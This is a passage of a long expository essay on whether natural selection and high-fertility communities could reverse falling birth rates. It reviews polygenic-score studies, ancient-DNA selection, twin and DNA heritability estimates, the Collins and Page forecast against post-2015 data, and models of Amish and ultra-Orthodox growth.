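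Again, many traits moved in the opposite direction to the one selection was favouring. Americans have been smoking less, living longer and having children later. Depression and asthma became more common, in line with the genetic trend, but far too quickly for selection to be the main reason.

Another method is to search directly for alleles associated with family size. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues reported 43 regions of the genome linked to how many children people have or to childlessness, using data on more than 780,000 people of European ancestry. Many of these regions also affect reproductive biology, such as age at puberty or menopause, sex hormone levels, and endometriosis. One contains fatty-acid-processing genes that had already been under selection for thousands of years.

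Common alleles that slightly lower schooling are associated with having more children, but rare mutations that lower it a lot are an exception. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, review evidence from Britain that rare mutations with larger harmful effects on intelligence and education reduce the number of children people have, especially among men.

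### How far can we trust the scores?

A score built from ordinary population data partly reflects the family a person was born into. Parents who carry alleles linked to schooling tend to have more education, and so more money and books at home, and their children get both the alleles and the advantages. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* compared the education scores of 1,095 children with their achievement at age 16. Taking the parents' scores into account reduced the association between the two by 34%.

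Social class and place of birth have similar effects. In Britain, the education score explains only 1% of the differences in height between individuals but 64% of the differences in average height between regions, which is more than the score for height explains. Abdellaoui and colleagues think this is because people with high education scores tend to live in richer areas, where children grow taller. According to their review, the best education scores explain 12–16% of differences in schooling among Europeans, and about half of that comes from resources clustering in families and people choosing partners like themselves.

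The alleles are becoming rarer whatever the cause, but these problems affect what we can infer from the decline. Some of the alleles may be declining because they are common in social classes that have small families, and not because they make anyone better at school or more ambitious.

Relying on volunteers also creates a bias, because people who join UK Biobank are healthier and better educated than the rest of the country. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reweighted the sample to resemble the population it came from, the slopes grew by 48% on average. Their volunteers were all born before 1970, so the same slopes may not hold for people having children now.

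The DNA results come almost entirely from people of European ancestry and do not justify comparing ancestry groups. Allele frequencies differ between populations for many reasons, including chance, and a score that works fairly well in one population can be misleading in another. For this reason, *The Bell Curve Revisited*, which tests claims about intelligence and class in the United States, makes no genetic comparison between racial groups. The slopes describe differences in family size within a population and do not explain why populations differ.

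### Ten thousand years of selection

Ancient DNA gives a much longer record than any survey. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and 6,438 living people. New data on 10,016 of the ancient people made the study far larger than any before it.

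The main difficulty is migration. If farmers move into a region and replace foragers, thousands of allele frequencies change at once, even if none of the alleles is useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict which alleles that person would carry, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If an allele keeps becoming more common over time by more than ancestry predicts, selection is the likely reason.

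They found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of directional selection, which pushes an allele's frequency steadily up or down. The typical strength of selection was 0.86%, enough to take an allele from 10% of the population to about 33% in 10,000 years. Earlier studies had reported 38 places outside the main immune region, but only 18 of them passed this test. Most of the others seem to have been false positives caused by mixing between populations.

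Directional selection caused only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies. The rest came from migration, chance and other kinds of selection.

Many of the alleles that selection did favour affect blood and immunity. One that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. An allele that makes tuberculosis much more dangerous rose to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. The team suggest that the diseases people faced had changed. We would expect immunity to play a large role when most of the opportunity for selection came from early deaths.

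Akbari and colleagues also tracked polygenic scores. Over 10,000 years, the score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations and the one for body fat fell by about 1.0. The score for schooling rose by 0.63, and most of that rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. They found the same trend using allele effects measured in East Asia, so European migrations are unlikely to explain it.

For most of this time almost nobody went to school, so selection must have favoured these alleles for some other effect. They overlap heavily with alleles that protect against type 2 diabetes, so the benefit may not have been mental.

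The recent Icelandic change is in the opposite direction and looks much faster. The ancient score rose by 0.63 standard deviations over 10,000 years, or about 0.0006 per decade, while the Icelandic score fell by 0.010 per decade. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores and the ancient rate is an average over faster and slower periods. But it shows that selection can turn against alleles it once favoured when living conditions change.

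### Does status still pay in children?

Before industrialisation, wealth seems to have helped people leave descendants. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe a study of about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth century onwards, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Fewer of the rich men's children died, and rich men probably found it easier to marry. A man who worked hard for money and rank would have spread his genes by doing so, whether or not he cared about having many children. After the Industrial Revolution, people with higher incomes came to have smaller families than people with lower incomes in much of the world.

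Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the present pattern with an economic theory of fertility. Higher wages make children easier to afford, which economists call the income effect. They also make time off work more costly, which is the substitution effect. Suppose a person earns a wage $W$, each child takes up a share $b$ of their working time, and they have $N$ children. Their income is $Y = (1 - bN)W$, and they choose $N$ to maximise

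$$U = u(Y) + aN$$

where $u(Y)$ is the satisfaction they get from income and $a$ is how much they want each child. A higher wage changes the appeal of another child by

$$-b\,u'(Y) - b\,Y\,u''(Y)$$

The first term is the substitution effect and the second is the income effect. The income effect is positive because each extra pound brings less satisfaction than the last, which makes $u''$ negative. If the value of an extra pound falls as $Y^{-\sigma}$, the two terms add up to $-b(1-\sigma)Y^{-\sigma}$. For any $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, the sum is negative but gets closer to zero as income rises. With $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, the effect is half as large for someone with four times the income.

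The theory therefore predicts that people with alleles linked to higher earnings will have fewer children, especially among the poor and among single parents, for whom each child takes more time. The British data fit this prediction well. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also tested the theory directly by calculating how much of the link between each score and family size is explained by education. The share was typically about a quarter, which they consider an underestimate because years of education are a crude measure of earning power.

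A taste for risk, another possible explanation, predicts how many children people have, but accounting for it changed the slopes by only about 2%. Welfare payments can't easily explain the pattern either, because it stayed much the same while payments varied widely.

The American results support the theory less strongly. The slopes were larger among poorer and unmarried people, as predicted, but there was little evidence that they were larger among people with less education or those who became parents young. Hugh-Jones and Edwards point out that any theory in which education reduces fertility would predict the overall pattern.

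The economic theory, if right, explains why it can make sense for well-paid people to have small families, given what they want, but it doesn't show that people's motives still serve fitness. The person in the model values income for its own sake and gives up children to get more of it. Someone who cared only about leaving descendants would want money only to raise more of them, so a higher wage would never lead that person to have fewer.

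The link between higher education scores and fewer children reverses among older parents. In Britain, among mothers who had their first child at 22 or later, those with higher scores tended to have more children. In Iceland, the link disappears when births to women aged 21 or younger are left out, and after 30, women with high scores have more children than other women. These women don't seem to want children less. They start later, and the children they have after 30 make up for those they didn't have between 22 and 30, but not for those that other women had before 22.

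This supports Cannell's view that the desire for children is still strong. But selection acts on a person's total number of children, and delaying motherhood is one of the main ways schooling reduces that number. If we compare only women who started late, we leave out most of that effect. A drive that leads people to study and build a career before having children still leaves them with fewer descendants on average.

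Status may also affect how many children men and women have in different ways. In Estonia, women with primary education averaged 2.14 children and those with higher education 1.74. Men showed the reverse pattern, with 1.64 for the least educated and 1.98 for the most. The register misses some fathers, probably more often those with little education, so the true gap between men is smaller. The advantage of educated men became clear among those born from the 1950s onwards, many of whom were still having children when the end of communism made education far more profitable. Similar differences between men and women appear in the Nordic countries.

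In Iceland, Kong and colleagues similarly found that men with more schooling had, if anything, slightly more children, although men with higher genetic scores for education had fewer. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that people of higher social status now seem to be starting to have larger families again in several rich countries. Successful men still have larger families in some places, so striving for status may still lead to more children for men there, even though it has meant fewer children for women over most of the past century and the alleles linked to schooling have become less common.

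None of these studies measured ambition, or any other motive, directly. The spread of some alleles shows only that their carriers have more children than other people do. This could happen even if every motive had become a poor guide to fitness, as long as each failed some people more than others. Evidence that selection is strengthening the desire for descendants would matter more to Cannell's argument, because he expects this to happen when other drives fail. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether their scores reflected a stronger wish for children, the $a$ in their model. They rejected the idea because such a wish should make more difference among people with higher earning power, but the slopes they found were weakest in that group.

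## How heritable is the number of children, and how fast could it raise fertility?

In rich countries, genetic differences seem to account for 10% to 40% of the variation in how many children people have. Parents with alleles for larger families pass them on to more children, so selection should gradually raise birth rates. In the best-known forecast, this effect adds about 0.3 births per woman each generation, which would bring Europe back above replacement well before 2100. But birth rates have fallen since that forecast appeared, and the effect is probably smaller than the forecasters assumed.

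### Why heritable variation disappears and returns

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation, in a given population and period, that is associated with genetic differences. We might expect the heritability of the number of children to be almost zero, because selection should make alleles with a large effect on fertility either nearly universal or extinct. For example, if an allele gives its carriers 5% more surviving children than other people have, selection takes it from 10% of the population to 99% in about 140 generations. After that, it explains almost none of the differences in how many children people have.

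The geneticist Ronald Fisher described this process in a 1930 theorem, which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. According to Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, researchers neglected the genetics of fertility partly because they took the theorem to mean that fertility should have zero heritability. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* calls this a misinterpretation, since Fisher thought that human fertility was moderately heritable. One reason heritability can stay above zero is that new mutations keep adding genetic variation. But selection limits how common the alleles that cause infertility can become, as Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues (2025) note in *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits*.

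A change in living conditions can create heritable variation in the number of children without any new mutations. Where nobody has contraception, an allele that makes people keener to have babies would make little difference, because people who want sex have babies anyway. Once the pill is available, people with the allele might choose to have three children and people without it one, so an allele that had little effect on fitness for thousands of years would now have a large one.

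Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, think that something like this happened during the demographic transition. The inherited differences could be in the desire for children, but also in conscientiousness, in the ability to earn enough to attract a partner, or in how easily people conceive. The demographer Richard Udry suggested a related reason in 1996, which is that people's own inclinations matter little when strict norms dictate when they marry and how many children they have, but matter more when they are free to choose.

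### What families and twins show

Fisher also made one of the first estimates, using records of about 2,000 British aristocrats. A woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A daughter gets half of her alleles from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother, so if the resemblance is genetic, the grandmother's effect should be about half the mother's, and it was. Because the mother's effect reflects only half of the daughter's alleles, Fisher doubled it and estimated heritability at about 0.4.

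If daughters had simply copied their mothers, the grandmother's effect would have been only about $0.21 \times 0.21$, or 0.04. But aristocratic families also pass down wealth, rank and religion. If half of such an influence carried over from each generation to the next, it would produce the same figures as genes.

Twins are better for separating the two. Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds grow up together, so genes are the likely reason if identical twins are more alike. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959. The correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal ones. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of heritability:

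$$h^2 \approx 2 \times (0.30 - 0.13) = 0.34$$

In the full statistical model, the heritability of the number of children was about 0.30 for both men and women. Growing up in the same home had no detectable effect, so the remaining 70% of the variation came from things that twins don't share, such as their choice of partner, and from errors in the data.

The heritability of fertility has varied widely between generations of Danes. *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen, 1999) found that genes accounted for 30–50% of the variation among women born in 1880–90, who had their children while Danish birth rates were falling, and among those born after 1955. The figure was much smaller for women born before 1880 or between those two periods. The estimates for men were generally lower. Collins and Page describe heritability as close to zero before the demographic transition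 and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

Mills and Tropf describe a study of 100,000 pairs of siblings born in the Dutch province of Zeeland between 1810 and 1870. As Udry's hypothesis predicts, heritability also rose there during the transition, especially among women in towns or in places with a liberal religious climate.

Some of the genetic influence works through what people want. Rodgers and colleagues also asked the Danish twins when they had first tried to have a child. The heritability of age at first attempt was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, higher than for number of children. An allele that made conception difficult would not directly affect when people start trying. But only about 10% of the genetic variance in number of children was shared with age at first attempt. An American study found that genes also affect family size through how many children people say they want.

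These findings give some support to Cannell's expectation that selection will favour a desire for descendants if other drives fail, because that desire seems to vary genetically. They also suggest that the older drives now lead to children less reliably, since heritability rose once people could have sex without having children.

Twin studies have weaknesses, some of them specific to fertility. They can't include people without siblings, who come from the smallest families. The tendency to have fraternal twins is partly genetic, so fraternal twins may carry more alleles for high fertility than other people. And if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do, perhaps by having children at the same time, comparing the two groups exaggerates the role of genes.

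### Lower estimates from DNA

Geneticists can avoid these problems by studying people who aren't close relatives. By chance, some pairs of strangers share slightly more alleles than others. If people who share more alleles also have more similar numbers of children, genes probably explain some of the variation, and a statistical model can estimate how much.

In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) applied this method to about a million DNA sites in British and Dutch women. They estimated the heritability of the number of children at 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2. A smaller study of Bangladeshi women, *Genome-Wide Association Study of Parity in Bangladeshi Women*, gave 0.15, but its standard error of 0.24 makes the estimate almost useless.

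By comparison, a large review of twin studies put the heritability of reproductive traits at 0.31. The method used on the British and Dutch women relies on common alleles and can miss the effects of rare ones, so it probably underestimates heritability. Estimates from relatives may be too high because relatives share environments as well as genes.

The 2015 estimate may also be low because it combined women from two countries and several generations. In 2017, Tropf, Lee and colleagues (*Mega-analysis quantifies ‘hidden heritability’ due to heterogeneity*) tested how much such mixing matters, using DNA from 35,062 people in Australia, Britain, Estonia, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States. They first estimated heritability by assuming that genes had the same effects everywhere, then allowed for stronger effects among people from the same population and era. This made no difference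 for height, but for the number of children, the first estimate was up to 75% lower than the second.

An allele that raises height in Estonia therefore seems to raise it in Australia too, but an allele that goes with larger families in one place or generation may have little effect on family size in another. The team's simulations suggested that this inconsistency arose either because the studies measured the traits differently or because genes act differently in different environments. The second explanation seems more likely for the number of children, because people rarely make mistakes when reporting how many they have.

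### From heritability to a forecast

Collins and Page used heritability to forecast fertility with a formula that animal breeders have relied on since the 1930s. In this formula, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the trait's heritability multiplied by the difference between the parents' average and the population's average. The parents' average gives more weight to those with more offspring.

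If five women have one child each and another five have three each, the ten women average two children. Five of their 20 children come from families of one and 15 from families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the women's average. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ more children than the last.

In general, let $\phi_i$ be the share of women with $i$ children, $f$ the average and $V$ the variance. A share $i\phi_i/f$ of all children grow up in families of $i$, so the average family size from the children's point of view is

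$$\theta = \sum i \, \frac{i \, \phi_i}{f} = \frac{f^2 + V}{f} = f + \frac{V}{f}$$

The gap $\theta - f$ is therefore $V/f$, and the change per generation is

$$\Delta f = h^2 \, \frac{V}{f}$$

The gap is also the covariance in the Price equation when the trait is the number of children itself.

Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events that occur at a constant average rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so $V/f$ is 1 whatever the average number of children. Heritability estimates usually range from 0.2 to 0.4. Collins and Page used the midpoint, 0.3, which gives a rise of 0.3 births per woman per generation. They counted a generation as thirty years, so this comes to 0.05 births per woman every five years.

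They added this rule to the United Nations' projection method, but only for countries where the long fall in fertility had ended. In the UN's version, fertility in those countries drifts towards a long-term average. The table compares the median results.

| | Births per woman, 2095–2100: UN method | With heritability | Population in 2100: UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
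| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 | 660 million | 800 million |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 | 500 million | 650 million |

The European figure comes almost entirely from the formula. Fertility in Europe was about 1.6 in 2010–15, and seventeen steps of 0.05 raise it to 2.45. In Africa, the two versions barely differ because few countries complete the transition early enough for heritability to matter. Collins and Page estimate a less than 5% chance that world population will stop growing this century.

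### The record since 2015

So far, fertility has fallen, though by the formula it should have risen by about 0.1 births per woman between 2015 and 2025 in countries that had completed the transition. In the United States it fell from about 1.84 in 2015 to 1.64 in 2020, in Finland from 1.65 in 2015 to about 1.25 in 2024, and in South Korea from 1.24 to about 0.75 over the same period as in Finland. Part of such a fall can be temporary, because annual rates drop while women postpone births, but postponement would have to be extreme to hide a general rise.

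World fertility was 2.52 births per woman in 2010–15, and Collins and Page expected it to decline to 2.21 by the end of the century. The UN's figure for 2026 is already 2.23. The UN's method also did badly. Its projection for 2100 has fallen from the 11.3 billion people that Collins and Page used for comparison to 10.2 billion, and that drop of 1.1 billion is as large as the whole increase they attributed to heritability.

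An earlier version of the forecast was no more accurate. In the rich countries as a group, fertility rose from 1.56 in 1995–2000 to 1.66 in 2005–10. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that this was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement, driven by selection. The rise didn't last, and fertility in the United States, Japan and most of Europe is now lower than in 2010.

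Selection could still be acting despite this record. Ten years is only a third of a generation, and a rise of 0.1 is easy to miss when other causes are lowering fertility. A fall of 0.01 births per woman per year from those causes would cancel the whole predicted effect, and American fertility fell about four times as fast between 2015 and 2020.

Outside Estonia too, other causes have outweighed selection for an early first birth. By 2015, women in nearly all European countries were four or five years older at their first birth than in the 1970s. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues found signs of the same selection in British and Dutch DNA, and they call the delay an "evolutionary override" by the environment.

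Selection can apparently change the timing of births quite quickly when little else affects it. Collins and Richards cite a study of a French-Canadian population in which women's average age at first birth fell from 26 to 22 over 140 years. The researchers attributed the fall largely to selection. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* argues that such evolution could noticeably affect population projections. But the women in the French-Canadian study had no modern contraception and few reasons to delay having children.

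### How much depends on the assumptions?

Even if nothing else changes, 0.3 births per generation is probably too high, because real family sizes vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. The British women in the 2015 DNA study averaged 2.07 children with a standard deviation of 1.21, so the gap between $\theta$ and $f$ is $1.21^2/2.07$, or about 0.71. For the Dutch women it is 0.64, and *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* gives figures that imply about 0.80 for UK Biobank volunteers. Many couples in these populations aim for two children, which reduces the variance.

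The next table shows how long fertility would take to rise from 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman under different assumptions. The last column estimates how far the annual number of births would fall before it stabilised, using the earlier equation for surviving daughters and assuming that 97% of girls reach childbearing age.

| Heritability | Gap | Added births per woman, per generation | Generations to reach 2.1 | Lowest number of births, compared with the start |
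|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 4.3 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 8.6 | 21% |

With the DNA-based heritability of 0.1, recovery takes more than 250 years, and births fall by about four-fifths before then. Humans would still be in no danger of extinction, which gives some support to the argument that selection would rescue a shrinking population. But selection might act too slowly to prevent a very large decline.

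All four rows assume that heritability stays constant, but it changed in Denmark. It could fall again if a war, an economic crisis or a new set of strict norms limited people's choices, and selection would then be slower. Successful selection should also lower heritability eventually, because the favoured alleles would become common and leave little genetic variation. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* objects that modern birth rates depend mostly on social and economic circumstances, so people with genes for high fertility may still stop at one child. This is a good objection to forecasts based on how easily people conceive. It is a weaker objection to forecasts based on genes that affect how many children people want, although expensive housing or the lack of a partner can also leave people with fewer children than they want.

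For fertility to keep rising, the same alleles must also be associated with large families in each generation. An allele that gave women more children in 1970 will have spread by now, but this raises today's birth rate only if the allele still has that effect. If only a quarter of the effect carried over from parents to children, as the 75% gap in the 2017 DNA study suggests, the forecast rise would shrink from 0.3 to under 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because the study compared people across countries as well as eras, and parents and children in one country usually live in more similar conditions.

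Collins and Page cite a study of Swedish twins in which the same genetic influences affected how many children and how many grandchildren people had. Like the Uppsala study, this is evidence against a hidden disadvantage to large families. It is weaker evidence that the alleles still raise fertility in the next generation, because someone with four children will usually have more grandchildren than someone with two even if all the children have families of ordinary size.

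The assumption that nothing new would reduce fertility has failed most clearly. Collins and Page state this assumption openly and say their forecast isn't definitive. Cultural change, they write, could speed up, slow down or delay the recovery, and a steady supply of new ways of living, such as virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people interact, could keep fertility low. But they also thought that people in rich countries might be adapting to modern life. Women there already had effective contraception and worked nearly as much as men, and almost no children died, so any further decline would need a different kind of cause. Finland fitted that description in 2015, and its fertility has since fallen by about a quarter.

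A more basic criticism is that, apart from random fluctuations, the formula always predicts rising fertility while any heritable variation remains, because heritability and variance can't be negative. Applied to the rich countries from 1950–55, when women averaged 2.81 births, it predicts about 3.26 by 1995–2000, but the actual figure was 1.56.

Collins and Page could reply that they apply the formula only after a country has completed its demographic transition, and that their historical data already include the fall since the 1950s. But they offer no way to tell in advance when a decline is over. In 2015, demographers counted Finland and the United States among the countries that had completed the transition, and fertility in both has fallen since.

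## Will families that have many children restore population growth?

Families that have many children could restore population growth, but only if enough of those children have large families too. The Amish of North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel easily meet this condition now. In most of the world, though, large families are getting smaller, and people from large families have only slightly more children than other people.

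The argument for a recovery is that if most women have one or two children, a few have six, and children take after their parents, people from large families will eventually become the majority. The population will then grow again, however few large families there were at the start. Unlike the forecast by Collins and Page, this argument doesn't depend on genes, because children can also inherit a religion or a way of life.

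### Two fast-growing communities

The Amish are Christians who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Very few outsiders join, but Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

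The college says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, there would be as many Amish in 285 years as there are people today. But the latest annual increase was only 2.5%, which would double the population every 28 years and delay that date by more than a century.

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, also called Haredim, follow Jewish religious law strictly and live mostly in their own neighbourhoods and towns. In Israel they numbered about 1.45 million in 2025, or 14% of the population, according to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). There were 750,000 in 2009. The community is growing by 4.2% a year, fast enough to double in 17 years. Ultra-Orthodox women averaged 6.5 births in 2021–23, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women in Israel.

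Ultra-Orthodox fertility in Israel is falling, however. It was 7.5 births per woman in 2003–05 and may now be below 6.5. Ynet's *Israel's high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* reports a research institute's estimate of 6.2, based on birth records. An estimated 13–14% of people also leave the community, according to All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel's demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline*. For these reasons, and because the present population may be smaller than people thought, one new projection puts the ultra-Orthodox at 20–22% of Israelis in 2065, compared with about a third in the usual forecast. In *The future of Israel's haredi population*, Kasnett quotes the demographer Alex Weinreb, who thinks their families are more likely to shrink to five children than to three or four.

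Neither community is big enough to affect the world's population soon. Suppose the Amish grew by 3% a year while the rest of the world's population shrank by 1% a year, roughly as it would at European birth rates. The total would fall for about 220 years, to around 1.2 billion, before Amish growth outweighed the decline. By then there would be almost 300 million Amish, about a quarter of humanity. They already start new settlements partly to get affordable farmland, and it is hard to know whether they could keep their way of life with so many people.

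### How fertility could fall and then recover

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models what happens when a new lifestyle leads people to have fewer children. In the model, people can pick up a lifestyle from their parents or from others, but they inherit lifestyle preferences from their parents, and these preferences affect which lifestyles they adopt.

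*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* presents a model in which 80% of people start with a hidden preference for low fertility. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads among these people and the birth rate falls. The others resist it and continue to have large families. If children nearly always inherit their parents' preferences, the resistant families eventually become the majority and fertility recovers.

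Some invented birth rates show how this works. Suppose women who adopt the new lifestyle average 0.8 surviving daughters, resistant women average 1.3, and every daughter adopts or resists the lifestyle as her mother did. The table starts with 100 women, just after the lifestyle has spread.

| Generation | Women with the new lifestyle | Resistant women | Total | Average daughters per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
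| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 64 | 26 | 90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 51 | 34 | 85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 41 | 44 | 85 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 33 | 57 | 90 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 26 | 74 | 100 | 1.17 |

The population shrinks by 15%, then returns to its original size after five generations. The average number of daughters per woman rises only because resistant women make up a larger share of each generation. No woman in the table has more daughters than her mother did.

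The recovery can fail if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. Suppose a second one arrives in generation 5 and attracts 80% of the women who resisted the first. Average fertility drops to 0.87 daughters, slightly lower than at the start. If this happened every five generations, the population would shrink in the long run. Kolk and his co-authors similarly concluded that low fertility can last only if people frequently invent new lifestyles that favour small families.

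Families that have many children may well restore population growth, but several different changes have reduced births. In England, couples began limiting births in the 1870s, and the pill arrived about ninety years later. In many countries, more people now have no children at all. A family unaffected by one of these changes could still be affected by the next. For example, someone whose religion forbids contraception might remain childless because they never find a partner.

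### Why an above-replacement group may not be enough

Some children from large families go on to have small families. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Research Note* that if enough of them do, a population can die out even though some of its members have more than enough children to replace themselves.

Their model has two types of women. A high-fertility woman has $F_H$ daughters on average, which is more than one, and a share $p_H$ of those daughters are also high-fertility. A low-fertility woman has $F_L$ daughters, which is less than one, and a share $p_L$ of them are also low-fertility. If there are $H$ high-fertility women and $L$ low-fertility women now, the numbers in the next generation are

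$$H' = p_H F_H H + (1-p_L) F_L L \qquad L' = (1-p_H) F_H H + p_L F_L L$$

In the simplest case, daughters of low-fertility women never switch, so $p_L = 1$. The number of high-fertility women is then multiplied by $p_H F_H$ in each generation, and the whole population eventually shrinks if

$$p_H F_H < 1$$

If high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters and 80% of those daughters stay high-fertility, $p_H F_H$ is 0.96. The high-fertility group therefore shrinks by 4% per generation, even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

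Arenberg and colleagues' main example also lets daughters switch from low to high fertility. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. Whatever the starting numbers, about 755 of every 1,000 women are eventually high-fertility. Those 755 women have 906 daughters, of whom 725 are high-fertility and 181 are low-fertility. The other 245 women have 81 daughters, of whom 20 are high-fertility and 61 are low-fertility. The next generation has 745 high-fertility women and 242 low-fertility women, or 987 in all, so the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

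Their general condition for decline can be rearranged as

$$p_H F_H + \frac{(1-p_H)F_H \, (1-p_L)F_L}{1 - p_L F_L} < 1$$

The first term is the number of a high-fertility woman's daughters who are also high-fertility, which is 0.96 in the example. The second is the number of high-fertility descendants she gains when a low-fertility branch of her family returns to high fertility, which is about 0.026. The total is about 0.986, not quite enough to replace her.

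Fertility still runs in families in this shrinking population. Women with high-fertility mothers average 1.03 daughters, and women with low-fertility mothers average 0.55. A researcher who surveyed these women would find a strong link between mothers' and daughters' fertility, and might wrongly conclude that growth was bound to return.

However, the population in this example would grow if 82% of high-fertility women's daughters stayed high-fertility instead of 80%. The model therefore shows that a recovery isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. How likely it is depends on the real values of $p_H$ and $F_H$.

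The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox are both far above the borderline. If 97% of girls survive to childbearing age, an Amish woman with five births has about 2.4 surviving daughters. If 85% of them stay, $p_H F_H$ is about 2.0. For the ultra-Orthodox it is about 2.7. Departures would stop either community's growth only if its fertility fell to about 2.5 births per woman. If ultra-Orthodox fertility continued to fall by one birth every 18 years, it would reach that level in about 70 years.

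### Are large families staying large?

Most groups with high fertility are much larger and less separate than the Amish. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mainly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. They compared how many children women had by age 30, grouping the women by five-year periods of birth from 1950 to 1989. The number fell in all but two countries. Delayed births don't explain the whole decline, because it also appears among older women, whose births after 30 the researchers could count.

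In India, fertility fell among women in the north and south, in cities and the countryside, among Muslims and non-Muslims, and among women with and without any education. It fell in all 16 combinations of these groups, including those where it had been highest. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

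This evidence shows that high fertility in one generation often doesn't last into the next. Some groups may still stay above replacement, since a falling birth rate can level off above two children per woman. Small groups can also behave differently from the larger population they belong to. The Amish, for example, make up only about 0.1% of Americans, so we can learn very little about them from national averages.

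Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how much large families have already raised birth rates, using surveys that asked women in 40 developing countries about their children and siblings. Among women born in 1980–84, each extra sibling was associated with only 0.02 to 0.03 more children by age 25. A woman with ten siblings therefore had, on average, about a quarter of a child more by that age than an only child.

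To work out the effect on average fertility, Vogl uses a formula much like the one Collins and Page use:

$$\Delta = \beta \, \frac{V}{f}$$

Here $f$ is the average family size in the parents' generation, $V$ is its variance, and $\beta$ is the number of extra children associated with each extra sibling. Because $\beta$ is estimated from the survey data, it reflects upbringing and social class as well as genes. In populations with fewer than three births per woman, the effect raised fertility by about 4% on average. For a country with 2.5 births per woman, that is about 0.1 extra births per woman, a third of what Collins and Page expect selection to add in each generation.

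The effect was even weaker when birth rates first began to fall, because the largest families were the first to have fewer children. In many poor countries, better-off parents once had more children than poorer parents and could also afford to send them to school. Those children grew up to have small families, since educated women had begun to limit births. In some of the older African generations in Vogl's data, women with ten siblings had, on average, about three more years of schooling than women with none, and a third of a child fewer.

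Later the pattern reversed, and poorer parents had the larger families. Bolivian women born in 1945–54 had no more children if they came from large families, but for those born in 1975–83, each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by age 25. The effect of large families on birth rates therefore grew as fertility fell, which gives some support to the expectation of a recovery.

This link between generations is still positive in the 28 developed countries covered by *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, but it is no longer getting stronger. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that it has weakened in France, where, after allowing for social and economic differences, it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

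### Can selection keep up with cultural change?

The share of children who stay in a high-fertility group may rise through selection. Suppose every woman in such a group has 1.2 daughters, and on average 80% of daughters stay, as in Arenberg and colleagues' example. Suppose also that half the families keep 90% of their daughters and the other half only 70%, perhaps because some are stricter or happier, and that daughters who stay later keep the same share of their own daughters as their mothers did. The first half then grows by 8% per generation and the second shrinks by 16%. The group as a whole shrinks by about 7% over three generations, but returns to its original size after seven and continues to grow.

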